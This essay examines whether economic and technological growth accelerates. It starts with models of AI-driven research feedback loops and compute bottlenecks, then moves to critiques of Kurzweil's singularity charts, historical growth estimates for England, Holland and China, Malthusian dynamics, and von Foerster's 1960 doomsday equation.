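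A shortage of compute for training could have a similar effect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also grows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on both compute and training data among the things that could slow software progress.

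### When people still do part of the work

The basic model also treats one excellent researcher as equivalent to some number of poor ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, a million copies of an AI system may be unable to do a task that one copy cannot do.

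Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which matter, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. Capability limits how fast research can go, even with unlimited AI labour. The table shows this maximum speed relative to that of research by people alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if tasks can't replace one another | Ceiling if the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 |
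|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× |

The middle column follows Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the tasks, all the people can move to the remaining 10%, so those tasks get ten times as much attention. The last column is higher because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others.

For growth to keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of people, each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both the AI workforce and the ceiling that human tasks place on research speed. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, the AI workforce grows too slowly for the increasing number of tasks it has to cover. In this model, AI never has to automate research completely, as long as the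 share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. However, the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of experiments could still stop the acceleration even when both conditions are met.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) arrives at a similar list for research in general, from cancer treatment to software. In his model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

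Partial automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose an AI system spends half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI researchers know how to improve only the second. By Amdahl's law, they can't quite double the whole system's efficiency. Progress accelerates at first and then stalls until someone improves the other process. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double that utilization.

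More generally, Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop as a chain in which better algorithms raise AI capability, higher capability raises research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If *r* is 2 but a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort by only 0.4%, the product is 0.8 and growth fades. The basic model assumes that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort by 1%, because it treats AI labour as proportional to the efficiency of the software.

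### When compute grows too

Most of these results hold compute fixed, which is reasonable for a process that lasts months. Over several years, though, better AI would bring in money for more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with the feedback between fields of research. Growth can then explode even if neither feedback is strong enough alone, as long as together they outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, the model reached infinity within six years when AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if AI took over tasks quickly enough.

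Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or increases chip production. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop 65% and the chip production loop 80%. The loops more likely to overcome diminishing returns probably also take longer to complete each cycle, because better chips may need new manufacturing equipment and more chips need more factories.

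## Why does human progress look flat and then vertical on a chart?

Many people get their sense that history has accelerated from a familiar chart of world output or income per person over the last two thousand years or more. The line stays close to the bottom for almost the whole chart, turns upward in the last two or three centuries, and is nearly vertical by the end. The chart's linear scale is part of the reason it looks as if nothing happened for most of history and then growth suddenly took off. On that scale, anything that grows by a constant percentage for long enough produces the same shape.

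### A thousand years at 1%

Suppose a country's output grows by 1% every year for 1,000 years. Output doubles about every 70 years and finishes about 21,000 times as large as it started. On an ordinary chart, the line reaches only 5% of its final height after 700 years, and half of the total rise comes in the last 70.

Where the curve appears to turn upward depends on where the chart ends. On this chart, the country seems to start modernizing around year 700. If we cut the chart off at year 700 and stretch what remains to fill the page, the curve has the same shape, but the turn now seems to come around year 400.

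| Year | Output | Height on a chart ending in year 1000 | Height on a chart ending in year 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 54 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 700 | 1,059 | 5% | 100% |
| 900 | 7,749 | 37% | – |
| 1000 | 20,959 | 100% | – |

A line growing at a constant rate reaches 5% of its final height about 4.3 doublings before the end of the chart. That is 300 years before the end at 1% annual growth, 150 years at 2%, and less than nine years at the pace of Moore's Law. The early part looks flat only if the chart covers many more doublings than that. At 0.1% a year, for example, output grows only 2.7-fold in 1,000 years, so the line is nearly straight.

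### The "knee" of the curve

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, called the apparent turn the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and wrote that technology was just beginning to reach it. Modis (2006) replied in *The Singularity Myth* that an exponential has no knee. He drew the same exponential at four vertical scales, and the knee seemed to be near time 70 on the first chart and near time 7 on the last.

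The same problem affects one of Kurzweil's forecasts. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 1,000 times as much progress as the twentieth. But if progress had always followed this rule, the twentieth century would also have brought roughly 1,000 times as much as the nineteenth, and people in 1900 could have made the same forecast about their own future.

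A knee in a curve can mean something if we define it by a level instead of a shape. Kurzweil tells a story about a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of his lake. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it and his fish are dead. The last few doublings matter however we draw the chart, because the lake has a definite size. To show that technology is near a knee in this sense, Kurzweil has to say what level of technology would transform society and why, which he can't work out from the shape of the curve.

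### Kurzweil's milestone chart

Kurzweil also drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which covers major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes use a log scale. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil concluded that evolution, first biological and then technological, had accelerated continually.

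The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but asked why the singularity was still 40 years away when the chart implied it was imminent.

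Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in the Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, first posted in 2006, that a chart of progress seems to turn vertical at whatever time it is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have shown the singularity happening then. He says the same would have been true when radio was new or when the first cities appeared. Kelly also reproduces drawings by Philip Winston, the first of which shows a curve that looks vertical at its right-hand edge. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the part that looked vertical looks flat, and a new vertical part appears at the new edge.

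On the milestone chart, the reason is the time axis, which counts backwards from the day the chart was drawn. On a log scale the axis never reaches zero, because 10 years ago is followed by 1 year ago, a tenth of a year ago and so on. The straight line means that the wait for the next event is a roughly fixed share of the time left before the present. If that share is a half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Extending the line then requires infinitely many events, as in Yudkowsky's series of halving intervals, and they always converge on the date the chart was drawn, whatever that date is.

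We can check Kelly's claim about 1800 with Modis's data. Modis combined lists of important events into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil also used. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives their dates. Some look odd because they are averages over clusters of events. For each milestone, the table shows what fraction of the time remaining until 2000, 1800 or 1500 had passed when the next milestone arrived.

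| Milestone | Years to the next | Share of time left until 2000 | Until 1800 | Until 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 8,200 | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| First cities | 6,093 | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 997 | 41% | 45% | 51% |
| Zero, fall of Rome | 901 | 63% | 73% | 96% |
| Printing press | 316 | 59% | 93% | – |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | 55% | – | – |
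| Modern physics, electricity | 50 | 50% | – | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 90% | – | – |

In all three columns, the share stays near a half until the last one or two milestones. Even those milestones would lie close to the line on a chart that runs from billions of years down to tens of years. So someone with this list in 1500 or 1800 could have drawn much the same chart and extended it to a singularity in their own time. Kelly is right that the projected date is meaningless.

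However, the number of years between milestones, which falls from 8,200 to 45, doesn't depend on when anyone draws the chart. Kelly treats the chart as showing ordinary exponential growth. But if the economy had grown exponentially and every doubling counted as a milestone, the milestones would be evenly spaced and Kurzweil's line would be level. The axes can't make evenly spaced events appear to speed up, so if the acceleration is an illusion, it must come from the choice of events.

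### Which events make the list

Kurzweil expected the objection that the straight line depended on his own selection, so he showed the same trend in 15 lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Modis, who had collected most of the lists, replied that they weren't independent. One had come to him without dates, so he had added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and the other lists had influenced both. One source was a biology professor's assignment for a class. Kurzweil had also counted Modis's average of 13 of the other lists as a separate list.

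Better lists might still share a bias. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) considers the possibility that there has been no acceleration at all. We know more about recent events than distant ones, and Modis thought this alone could explain why milestones crowd together near the present. When someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. Kurzweil believed that combining the lists removed the noise. Combining them may cancel individual authors' quirks, but all the authors were looking back from roughly the same date.

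Forgetting could produce Kurzweil's straight line even if important events happened at a steady pace. Suppose the chance that an event gets onto a list is inversely proportional to its age. The period from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago is ten times as long as the period from 1,000 to 100 years ago, but each of its events is only a tenth as likely to be listed, so on average the two periods contribute the same number of events. The same is true of every tenfold step into the past, which gives the straight line. People in any century who forgot at this rate would draw the same chart.

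Modis doesn't think forgetting explains everything. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he repeats the argument but adds that the few most important milestones of the last 700,000 years have probably stayed in memory, and that his results depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for anyone to have forgotten. This is convincing for the printing press and the steam engine, but less so for the Stone Age, which left tools and hearths but little trace of changes in language or social life.

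There is another problem with using milestones to measure progress. Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all his milestones are equally important, which gives

change = constant ÷ years until the next milestone

So he doesn't measure change separately from the gaps between events. If the transistor mattered less than farming, progress has sped up less than his figures imply.

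Modis used the milestones to make forecasts. An exponential fitted to them, with each gap a little under half as long as the last, predicted five more between 2009 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. An S-curve fitted about as well and predicted the next two for 2033 and 2078. By Modis's count, none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential occurred. He has since counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, 28 years after the previous one. The exponential had predicted a gap of 14 years, and the S-curve 38. The 28-year gap is also shorter than the 45-year gap before it, so the slowdown he expects hasn't appeared even in his own count. But this is a single event, and Modis decided that it qualified.

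### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Drum by email and Kelly at greater length in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006). He called Drum's extension of the line "utterly invalid", for the same reasons Kelly had given. The chart's axis counts years before the present, so it has no room for the future, and he had used the chart only to show that acceleration had already happened. To make a forecast, he would put time on an ordinary axis and the quantity on a log scale, and he would still have to check that new technologies could keep the trend going. He suggested that people might legitimately extend a different chart from his book, which shows how long communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to come into mass use.

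He also repeated that he didn't expect infinite growth, and compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which outside observers can't easily see past. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that smooth growth can still transform the world once it reaches a high enough level. His example was the Arpanet, the network that became the Internet. When it grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million. The two increases look identical on a log scale, but the second had far greater consequences.

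The reply answers Drum's objection that extending the milestone line gives an absurd result, because Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests mainly on trends in computing power. The Arpanet example also answers part of Kelly's argument, since it shows that a particular level can matter even when nothing special happens to the curve. But forgetting is still a problem for the chart, even if it is only meant to show past acceleration.

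Kelly later accepted a similar point. When he republished the essay after twenty years, a reader objected that rescaling shows only that no point on the curve has a special growth rate. The reader argued that society might still reorganize abruptly, much as water freezes suddenly while the temperature falls steadily. Kelly agreed and said he had confused this kind of transition with an intelligence explosion. He thought such a transition could happen at any time, well before a singularity.

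### The log-scale test

Rescaling a chart can make steady growth look sudden, but it can't change the growth rate. A log scale shows that rate directly, because equal distances on it are equal multiples. If *y* is output, *y*₀ its starting level and *g* a constant growth rate, then

ln *y* = ln *y*₀ + *gt*

If the natural log of output is plotted against time, growth at a constant rate *g* appears as a straight line with slope *g*. Changing the units of output moves the line up or down, and stretching the time axis makes it less steep, but neither can bend it. If the figures are accurate, a bend is a real change in the growth rate. This holds only if the time axis is linear, unlike the one on Kurzweil's milestone chart.

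On an ordinary chart, a country that grows by 1% a year for 1,000 years looks flat and then vertical. So does one that grows by 0.1% a year for 700 years and then by 3% a year for 300. On a log scale, the first is a straight line, while the second bends at year 700, where its slope becomes about 30 times as steep. The ordinary chart hides that bend because the second country's output in year 700 is only about 0.01% of its final level, and the line doesn't seem to turn until around year 900. An ordinary chart can therefore show a turning point when the growth rate never changed, or make a real one appear two centuries late.

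Log charts can mislead too, particularly when the data are coarse. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ, using figures 50 years apart, and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. Data that sparse did not show the slowdown of the late twentieth century. When he used detailed twentieth-century data, the ceiling was about 9 billion. A gentle bend is also easy to miss by eye. Kurzweil drew the growth of American output as a straight band on a log scale, but Modis found that a slowing curve fitted about three times as well. Calculating the growth rate for each period is safer than judging whether a line looks straight.

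Constant growth alone can't explain the familiar chart of income per person. Suppose average income had grown by 1% a year for the last 1,000 years and reached about $20,000 today. People in the year 1000 would then have lived on about $1 a year, which is impossible. Growth must have been much slower for much of that time and then risen. But the chart doesn't show whether the growth rate rose once, in several steps or continuously, or whether it is still rising, because all of these histories look flat and then vertical on an ordinary scale. Only growth rates for separate periods can distinguish them.

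## What do detailed records show about growth before 1800?

To calculate growth rates for separate periods, historians need figures that are close together in time. Suppose income per person grows by 0.3% a year for 200 years, making people about 80% richer, then falls back to its starting level over the next 200. A historian with figures for only the first and last years would calculate a growth rate of zero for the whole 400 years.

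Sparse figures can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose income stays level for 350 years and then grows by 1.2% a year for 50 years, a total rise of 80%. An estimate based only on the first and last figures would show steady growth of 0.15% a year over the whole period.

The older estimates were also often guesses. Angus Maddison, an economist whose 2001 figures other economists used widely, covered only a few dates before the nineteenth century. Broadberry and Zhai (2025) point out in *Innovation and the Great Divergence* that he set a number of his figures at or close to $400 a year in 1990 prices, roughly the average if nearly everyone lived at bare subsistence, so part of the flat line was an assumption. Economic historians have since replaced many of the guesses with estimates from tax returns, parish registers, farm accounts and other records of the time.

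### England from 1270

In *British economic growth, 1270–1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) estimated output for every year of that period, for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain after that. *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020) describes their method. For farming, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, using the accounts of medieval manors, inventories of dead farmers' property and later farm records. For industry, they used sources such as export records for woollen cloth and the capacity of iron furnaces. For services, they estimated trade and government activity from tax and shipping records, but had to assume that housing and domestic service grew in line with population.

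The table gives average growth rates per year.

| Period | Income per person | Population | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1300s | −0.29% | 0.27% | −0.02% |
| 1300s–1350s | −0.12% | −0.52% | −0.64% |
| 1350s–1400s | 0.76% | −1.06% | −0.30% |
| 1400s–1450s | 0.15% | −0.21% | −0.06% |
| 1450s–1500s | 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| 1500s–1550s | −0.14% | 0.65% | 0.51% |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.19% | 0.62% | 0.81% |
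| 1600s–1650s | −0.10% | 0.51% | 0.41% |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.82% | −0.04% | 0.78% |
| 1700–1750s | 0.19% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44% | 0.77% | 1.21% |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74% | 1.34% | 2.08% |

Income per person in England slightly more than doubled between the 1270s and 1700, an average growth rate of just under 0.2% a year. Essentially all of that growth came in two half-centuries, and the gains and losses of the other seven periods nearly cancelled out. The first burst followed the Black Death, which arrived in 1348 and eventually killed about half the population. The survivors had more land and equipment each, so income per person rose even though total output fell. The second followed the Civil War of the 1640s, when the population had stopped growing.

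Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, tested whether these changes were large enough to distinguish from year-to-year noise. They fitted a series of straight lines to the log of income per person and found trend growth of 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03% afterwards. They treat the Black Death as a single jump that left income about 40% higher without changing the trend growth rate.

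On these figures, England's growth rate fell by two-thirds after 1707, so the country didn't accelerate smoothly into the industrial era. The result depends on the method, though. Crafts and Mills chose the dates of the breaks by eye, although they checked that nearby dates fitted less well. When they used a flexible curve instead of straight lines, the margins of error were so wide that no difference between periods was statistically significant.

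Some historians doubt that incomes rose at all over these centuries. Gregory Clark added up wages, rents and returns on capital instead of output, and found that incomes during the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. Broadberry attributes much of the disagreement to the length of the working year. Clark's sources give daily wages, and he assumed that the number of days worked per year never changed. If people gradually worked more days, their yearly income could rise while their daily wage stayed the same. If Broadberry is right, incomes did grow, but some of the growth came from more work rather than better technology.

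### Holland, Italy and China

Holland also has good records, and historians have measured its output directly from 1510. For Italy and Spain they use a shortcut. They first estimate how much food people bought, given wages and prices. For early modern Europe, they usually assume that a 10% rise in income raised food consumption by 5%. They then estimate the share of output that came from outside farming by looking at the share of people who lived in towns:

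total output = farm output ÷ (1 − non-farm share)

If farm output was 60 and the non-farm share estimated from the towns was 40%, total output was 100. This method is weak because a town might grow for other reasons. If a king moved his court there and thousands of servants followed, the formula would show economic growth even if output had not risen.

Broadberry estimates that Italian income per person rose from about $900 (in 1990 prices) in the early eleventh century to nearly $1,500 in 1300. Over the next five centuries, Italy and Spain alternated between growth and decline and ended with little or no gain. The table shows yearly growth rates for some of the periods that Broadberry and Zhai cover elsewhere. The Yangzi Delta, around modern Shanghai, was China's richest region for most of this time.

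| Place and period | Total output | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland, 1540s–1620s | 1.92% | 1.05% | 0.87% |
| Holland, 1620s–1660s | −0.18% | 0.68% | −0.86% |
| China, 980s–1120s | 0.78% | 0.87% | −0.09% |
| China, 1400s–1620s | 0.35% | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| China, 1690s–1840s | 0.40% | 0.70% | −0.30% |
| Yangzi Delta, 1620s–1690s | −0.15% | −0.48% | 0.33% |
| Yangzi Delta, 1690s–1840s | 0.17% | 0.40% | −0.23% |

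Income per person in Holland doubled in 80 years and then fell by almost 30% in 40 years. Broadberry and Zhai describe Dutch income as rising over the long run, but compounding their growth rates from the 1540s to the 1800s gives a fall of about 9%.

The Yangzi Delta is a real example of the sampling problem. Income there rose by about a quarter during the wars and population losses of the seventeenth century, then fell by nearly 30%. Figures for only the 1620s and the 1840s would show a decline of 0.05% a year, which would look flat on most charts.

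All these figures have sizeable margins of error. Broadberry reports that the Dutch estimates before 1510 could be wrong by 15% to 25%, and the Chinese ones before 1620 by 5% to 15%. An error of 20% at one end of a century changes the calculated growth rate by about 0.2 percentage points a year, as much as England's average growth rate before 1700. Over four centuries, the same error changes it by only 0.05 points. Historians can therefore be more confident that long-run growth was slow than that growth boomed in any particular half-century.

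The successor to Maddison's dataset now draws on the same kind of research. Its latest release, introduced by Bolt and van Zanden (2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), the release includes estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. These estimates show isolated cases of growth before 1820, but the world economy as a whole began to accelerate only after that date.

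### Where the gains went

Under China's Northern Song dynasty, total output roughly tripled between the 980s and the 1120s, while income per person fell by about 12%. The English economist Thomas Malthus described the mechanism behind such cases in 1798. When incomes rise, more children are born and fewer people die, so population grows. But the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and income per person falls again.

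In a simple model of where the benefits of an invention go, income per person is proportional to *A* ÷ *L*^0.7, where *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of workers. The exponent measures how strongly crowding reduces income, and a value of 0.7 fits medieval England. The table shows the effects of doubling technology.

| | Before | Just after the improvement | Once population has caught up |
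|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Population | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Income per person | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total output | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |

In this model, after technology doubles, income per person eventually returns to its earlier level because population grows. If technology improves slowly and steadily, population keeps pace and income per person never changes much. Income per person can therefore stay flat through centuries of growing knowledge, while population and total output grow at the same rate.

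Total output, though, is not a reliable measure of knowledge. Between the 1690s and the 1840s, under the Qing dynasty, China's output rose by about 80% while its population nearly tripled and income per person fell by more than a third. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of land, labour and capital, was falling slightly. China produced more mainly because more people were working. Under the Northern Song, by contrast, productivity had grown by 0.13% a year. Total output grew in both periods, but only the Northern Song growth fits the idea that better technology fed a larger population.

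### When did English productivity start to grow?

Productivity is therefore the best of these measures for a debate about accumulating knowledge, but nobody in the Middle Ages recorded it. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, infer it from two things that historians can estimate fairly well, wages and population. Their starting point is the relationship

ln *W* = constant + ln *A* − α ln *L*

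where *W* is the real wage, meaning what a day's pay could buy. If technology *A* doesn't change, wages fall when the number of workers *L* rises, and α determines by how much. To find α, they compared the 1340s with the 1360s. The plague killed a large part of the workforce between those decades for reasons that had nothing to do with the economy, so it worked like an experiment. The comparison gives an α of 0.7, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62%. Any wage change that population can't explain, they count as a change in productivity.

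Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. Then population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If technology had improved much in those 330 years, England could have supported the same number of people at higher wages. From the seventeenth century on, wages were higher than the old relationship between population and wages predicted, so productivity must have been rising.

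Bouscasse and colleagues first made this simple calculation, then built a fuller model that subtracts the effect of growing capital and lets land become less important after 1760. The table shows their estimates of productivity growth per decade.

| Period | Simple calculation | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1250 to about 1600 | 0% | 0% |
| About 1600 to the early 1800s | 4% | 2% |
| 1810 to 1860 | 19% | 5% |

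Around 1800, productivity growth becomes almost five times as fast in the simple calculation's column, but only two and a half times as fast in the full model's. Before steam engines, nearly all mechanical power came from animals, people, wind and water, and the animals and people needed farmland to feed them. Once coal could drive machines, a growing economy no longer ran short of land so quickly. In the full model, much of the faster growth in output comes from this change rather than from a faster flow of improvements.

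Growth was slow even in the modern-looking part of this record. At 2% a decade, productivity takes 350 years to double, and at 5% it takes 142.

The start date of 1600 is a best estimate. In the simple version, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60%, and before 1680 it is 73%. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also uncertain, with a plausible range from a fall of 1% a decade to a rise of 2%. Bouscasse and colleagues note that world population growth between 1200 and 1500 implies productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, well inside that range. At that rate, English productivity would have risen about 15% over 340 years, too little for their method to detect.

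They also disagree with Broadberry and Zhai, who find that British productivity rose strongly after the Black Death. Labour had become expensive, which gave cloth makers a reason to install water-powered fulling mills, which pounded woollen cloth to thicken it. The two sides probably disagree partly because they give land different weights in production. Broadberry and Zhai give it only 20%, so the extra land per survivor explains little of the rise in income, and they credit more of the rise to innovation. The fall in population explains nearly all of it if α is 0.7.

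### Efflorescences

The sociologist Jack Goldstone used the word "efflorescence" for a period when a pre-industrial society flourished without going on to modern growth. Holland's golden age is a well-known case. Such periods seem to contradict Malthus, since population growth should have cancelled out the gains.

Bouscasse and colleagues found that the Malthusian mechanism worked, but very slowly. Doubling real incomes raised England's population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half the loss. A rise in income would have faded at a similar speed. With a half-life of 100 years, a 50% gain in income would shrink to about 22% after a century and 11% after two. A few generations of modest improvement could therefore produce a golden age that lasted far longer than a lifetime but left no trace on a chart with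 one point every 500 years.

After the Black Death, Italy, Britain and the Netherlands all became richer, but only Britain and the Netherlands stayed richer once their populations recovered. Goldstone used the new estimates to argue that Europe pulled ahead of Asia only after 1800. In *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence*, Broadberry (2021) objected that Goldstone had failed to distinguish between two very different patterns of pre-industrial growth. Broadberry argued that northwest Europe got ahead mainly by having fewer and milder periods of decline, and that its growth in good periods was slowing.

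An economy that grows by 3% in half of all years and shrinks by 3% in the other half has no long-run growth. If it grows by only 2% in good years but shrinks by just 1% in one year out of four, it averages 1.25% a year. So the long-run growth rate can rise without any increase in the pace of invention. This complicates the reading of the historical record as a feedback loop in knowledge, because better government, fewer wars or more reliable food supplies could produce the same acceleration.

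### Coal, ships and human height

Physical quantities provide a check that doesn't depend on old prices. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, and we can calculate yearly growth rates from these estimates.

| Period | All energy | Energy without coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1750–1800 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
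| 1800–1850 | 2.6% | 0.6% |

England's energy use grew steadily for two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and coal already supplied half of it in 1700. This supports the view that something had changed there well before the factories appeared. Growth sped up sharply after 1750, and nearly all of it came from coal, while energy use from other sources rose much more slowly.

Shipping capacity follows the national accounts of Holland and Britain fairly closely. Broadberry and Zhai, citing Maddison, put the capacity of the Dutch merchant fleet at 232,000 tons in 1570, 568,000 in 1670 and 450,000 in 1780. Britain's capacity in the same years was 51,000, 260,000 and a million tons. The Dutch fleet shrank much less sharply than Dutch income per person fell in the mid-seventeenth century, so the shipping figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

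Badly fed children grow up shorter, so human height is evidence of living standards. Equitable Growth reports no consistent trend in heights between the invention of farming and the industrial age, and that upper-class children grew four to six inches taller than working-class ones. Most people's diets apparently didn't improve for thousands of years, as Malthus's mechanism would imply even if technology was advancing.

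### Did progress build on itself before industry?

The writer Jason Crawford argues that progress was already speeding up long before 1800. *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he serialised in the newsletter Roots of Progress, traces this progress back to the Stone Age. The oldest techniques for making stone tools produced about 10 millimetres of cutting edge per gram of stone, and some of the most advanced produced 25. Farming societies later added ploughs, looms, watermills, writing and printing. Crawford thinks that charts of income per person don't show these gains because of the Malthusian trap, and that total output shows them better. In his account, better technology creates larger markets, better ways to share ideas and more wealth to spend on invention, and each of these speeds up further progress. He compares the process to a heavy flywheel, which barely moves at first but gains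 speed with every push.

His main example is the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636. Working machines existed by the late 1700s, but farmers didn't widely adopt them until the mid-1800s. Inventors needed precise metal parts, skilled mechanics, investors and a way to deliver the product, and for a long time they had none of these. Once there were machine shops to build steam engines, those shops could make threshing machines too.

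Crawford is right that progress began before the Industrial Revolution. Flat income per person is not evidence against him, because population growth could have absorbed the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues also look for the causes of English growth well before the factories, and their candidates include printing and rising literacy.

The claim that progress kept speeding itself up has less support. If accumulated knowledge had driven growth on its own, productivity should have risen faster as the stock of knowledge grew. In England, productivity didn't rise measurably for more than three centuries, even though printing arrived during that time. China is harder still for the theory to explain. It had a huge population and had invented printing, gunpowder and the compass, yet Broadberry and Zhai estimate that its productivity growth was mostly negative in the centuries after the Northern Song.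 The Qing expansion shows that total output is also a weaker guide than Crawford suggests.

The medieval record can't count as evidence for Crawford's flywheel, though he could argue that a flywheel moves too slowly at first for anyone to measure, and that may be true. English productivity growth of 0.4% a decade would fit both his theory and the data, but so would no growth at all. Crawford himself writes that progress is not automatic and that history contains many episodes of stagnation and collapse. The threshing machine example shows convincingly that inventions depend on earlier inventions, but not that having more of them was enough to make the next ones come faster.

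### How much of a break remains?

Detailed data still show a change in growth around 1800, but it is smaller and more gradual than it looks if we assume there was no growth before then. The table compares growth in England or Britain shortly before and after the change, using four measures.

| Measure | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, per decade | 2% (1600–1800) | 5% (1810–1860) | 2.5-fold |
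| Income per person, per year | 0.27% (1707–1822) | 1.03% (after 1822) | 3.8-fold |
| Total output, per year | 0.49% (1700–1750s) | 2.08% (1800s–1850s) | 4.2-fold |
| Energy use, per year | 0.6% (1700–1750) | 2.6% (1800–1850) | 4.1-fold |

Income per person grew slightly faster in England in the late seventeenth century than in Britain in the first half of the nineteenth, and faster still in Holland's best decades. But England's earlier bursts of growth came when its population was falling or stagnant, which left more land for each person and couldn't continue for long. In the nineteenth century, British incomes rose while the population grew by more than 1% a year, a combination that the Malthusian mechanism had always prevented from lasting.

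The new growth also lasted. Holland's boom doubled income per person over 80 years, but income then fell. World income per person has risen almost 14-fold in the two centuries since 1820, or about 1.3% a year, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre.

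## Does long-run growth follow one accelerating curve?

British growth sped up several-fold around 1800. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes two possibilities: the speed-up was part of a continuous acceleration since the Stone Age, or it started a new growth mode, meaning a long period with its own roughly constant growth rate. If it was a new mode, a still faster one might follow. National records don't go back far enough to distinguish between the two, so researchers have turned to estimates for the whole world over 10,000 years or more.

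### Doomsday on Friday the 13th

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted an equation of this kind and got

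population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that population doubles each time the remaining time halves, as in Yudkowsky's series. In the formula, population becomes infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and von Foerster and his co-authors picked Friday, 13 November. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe this would happen.

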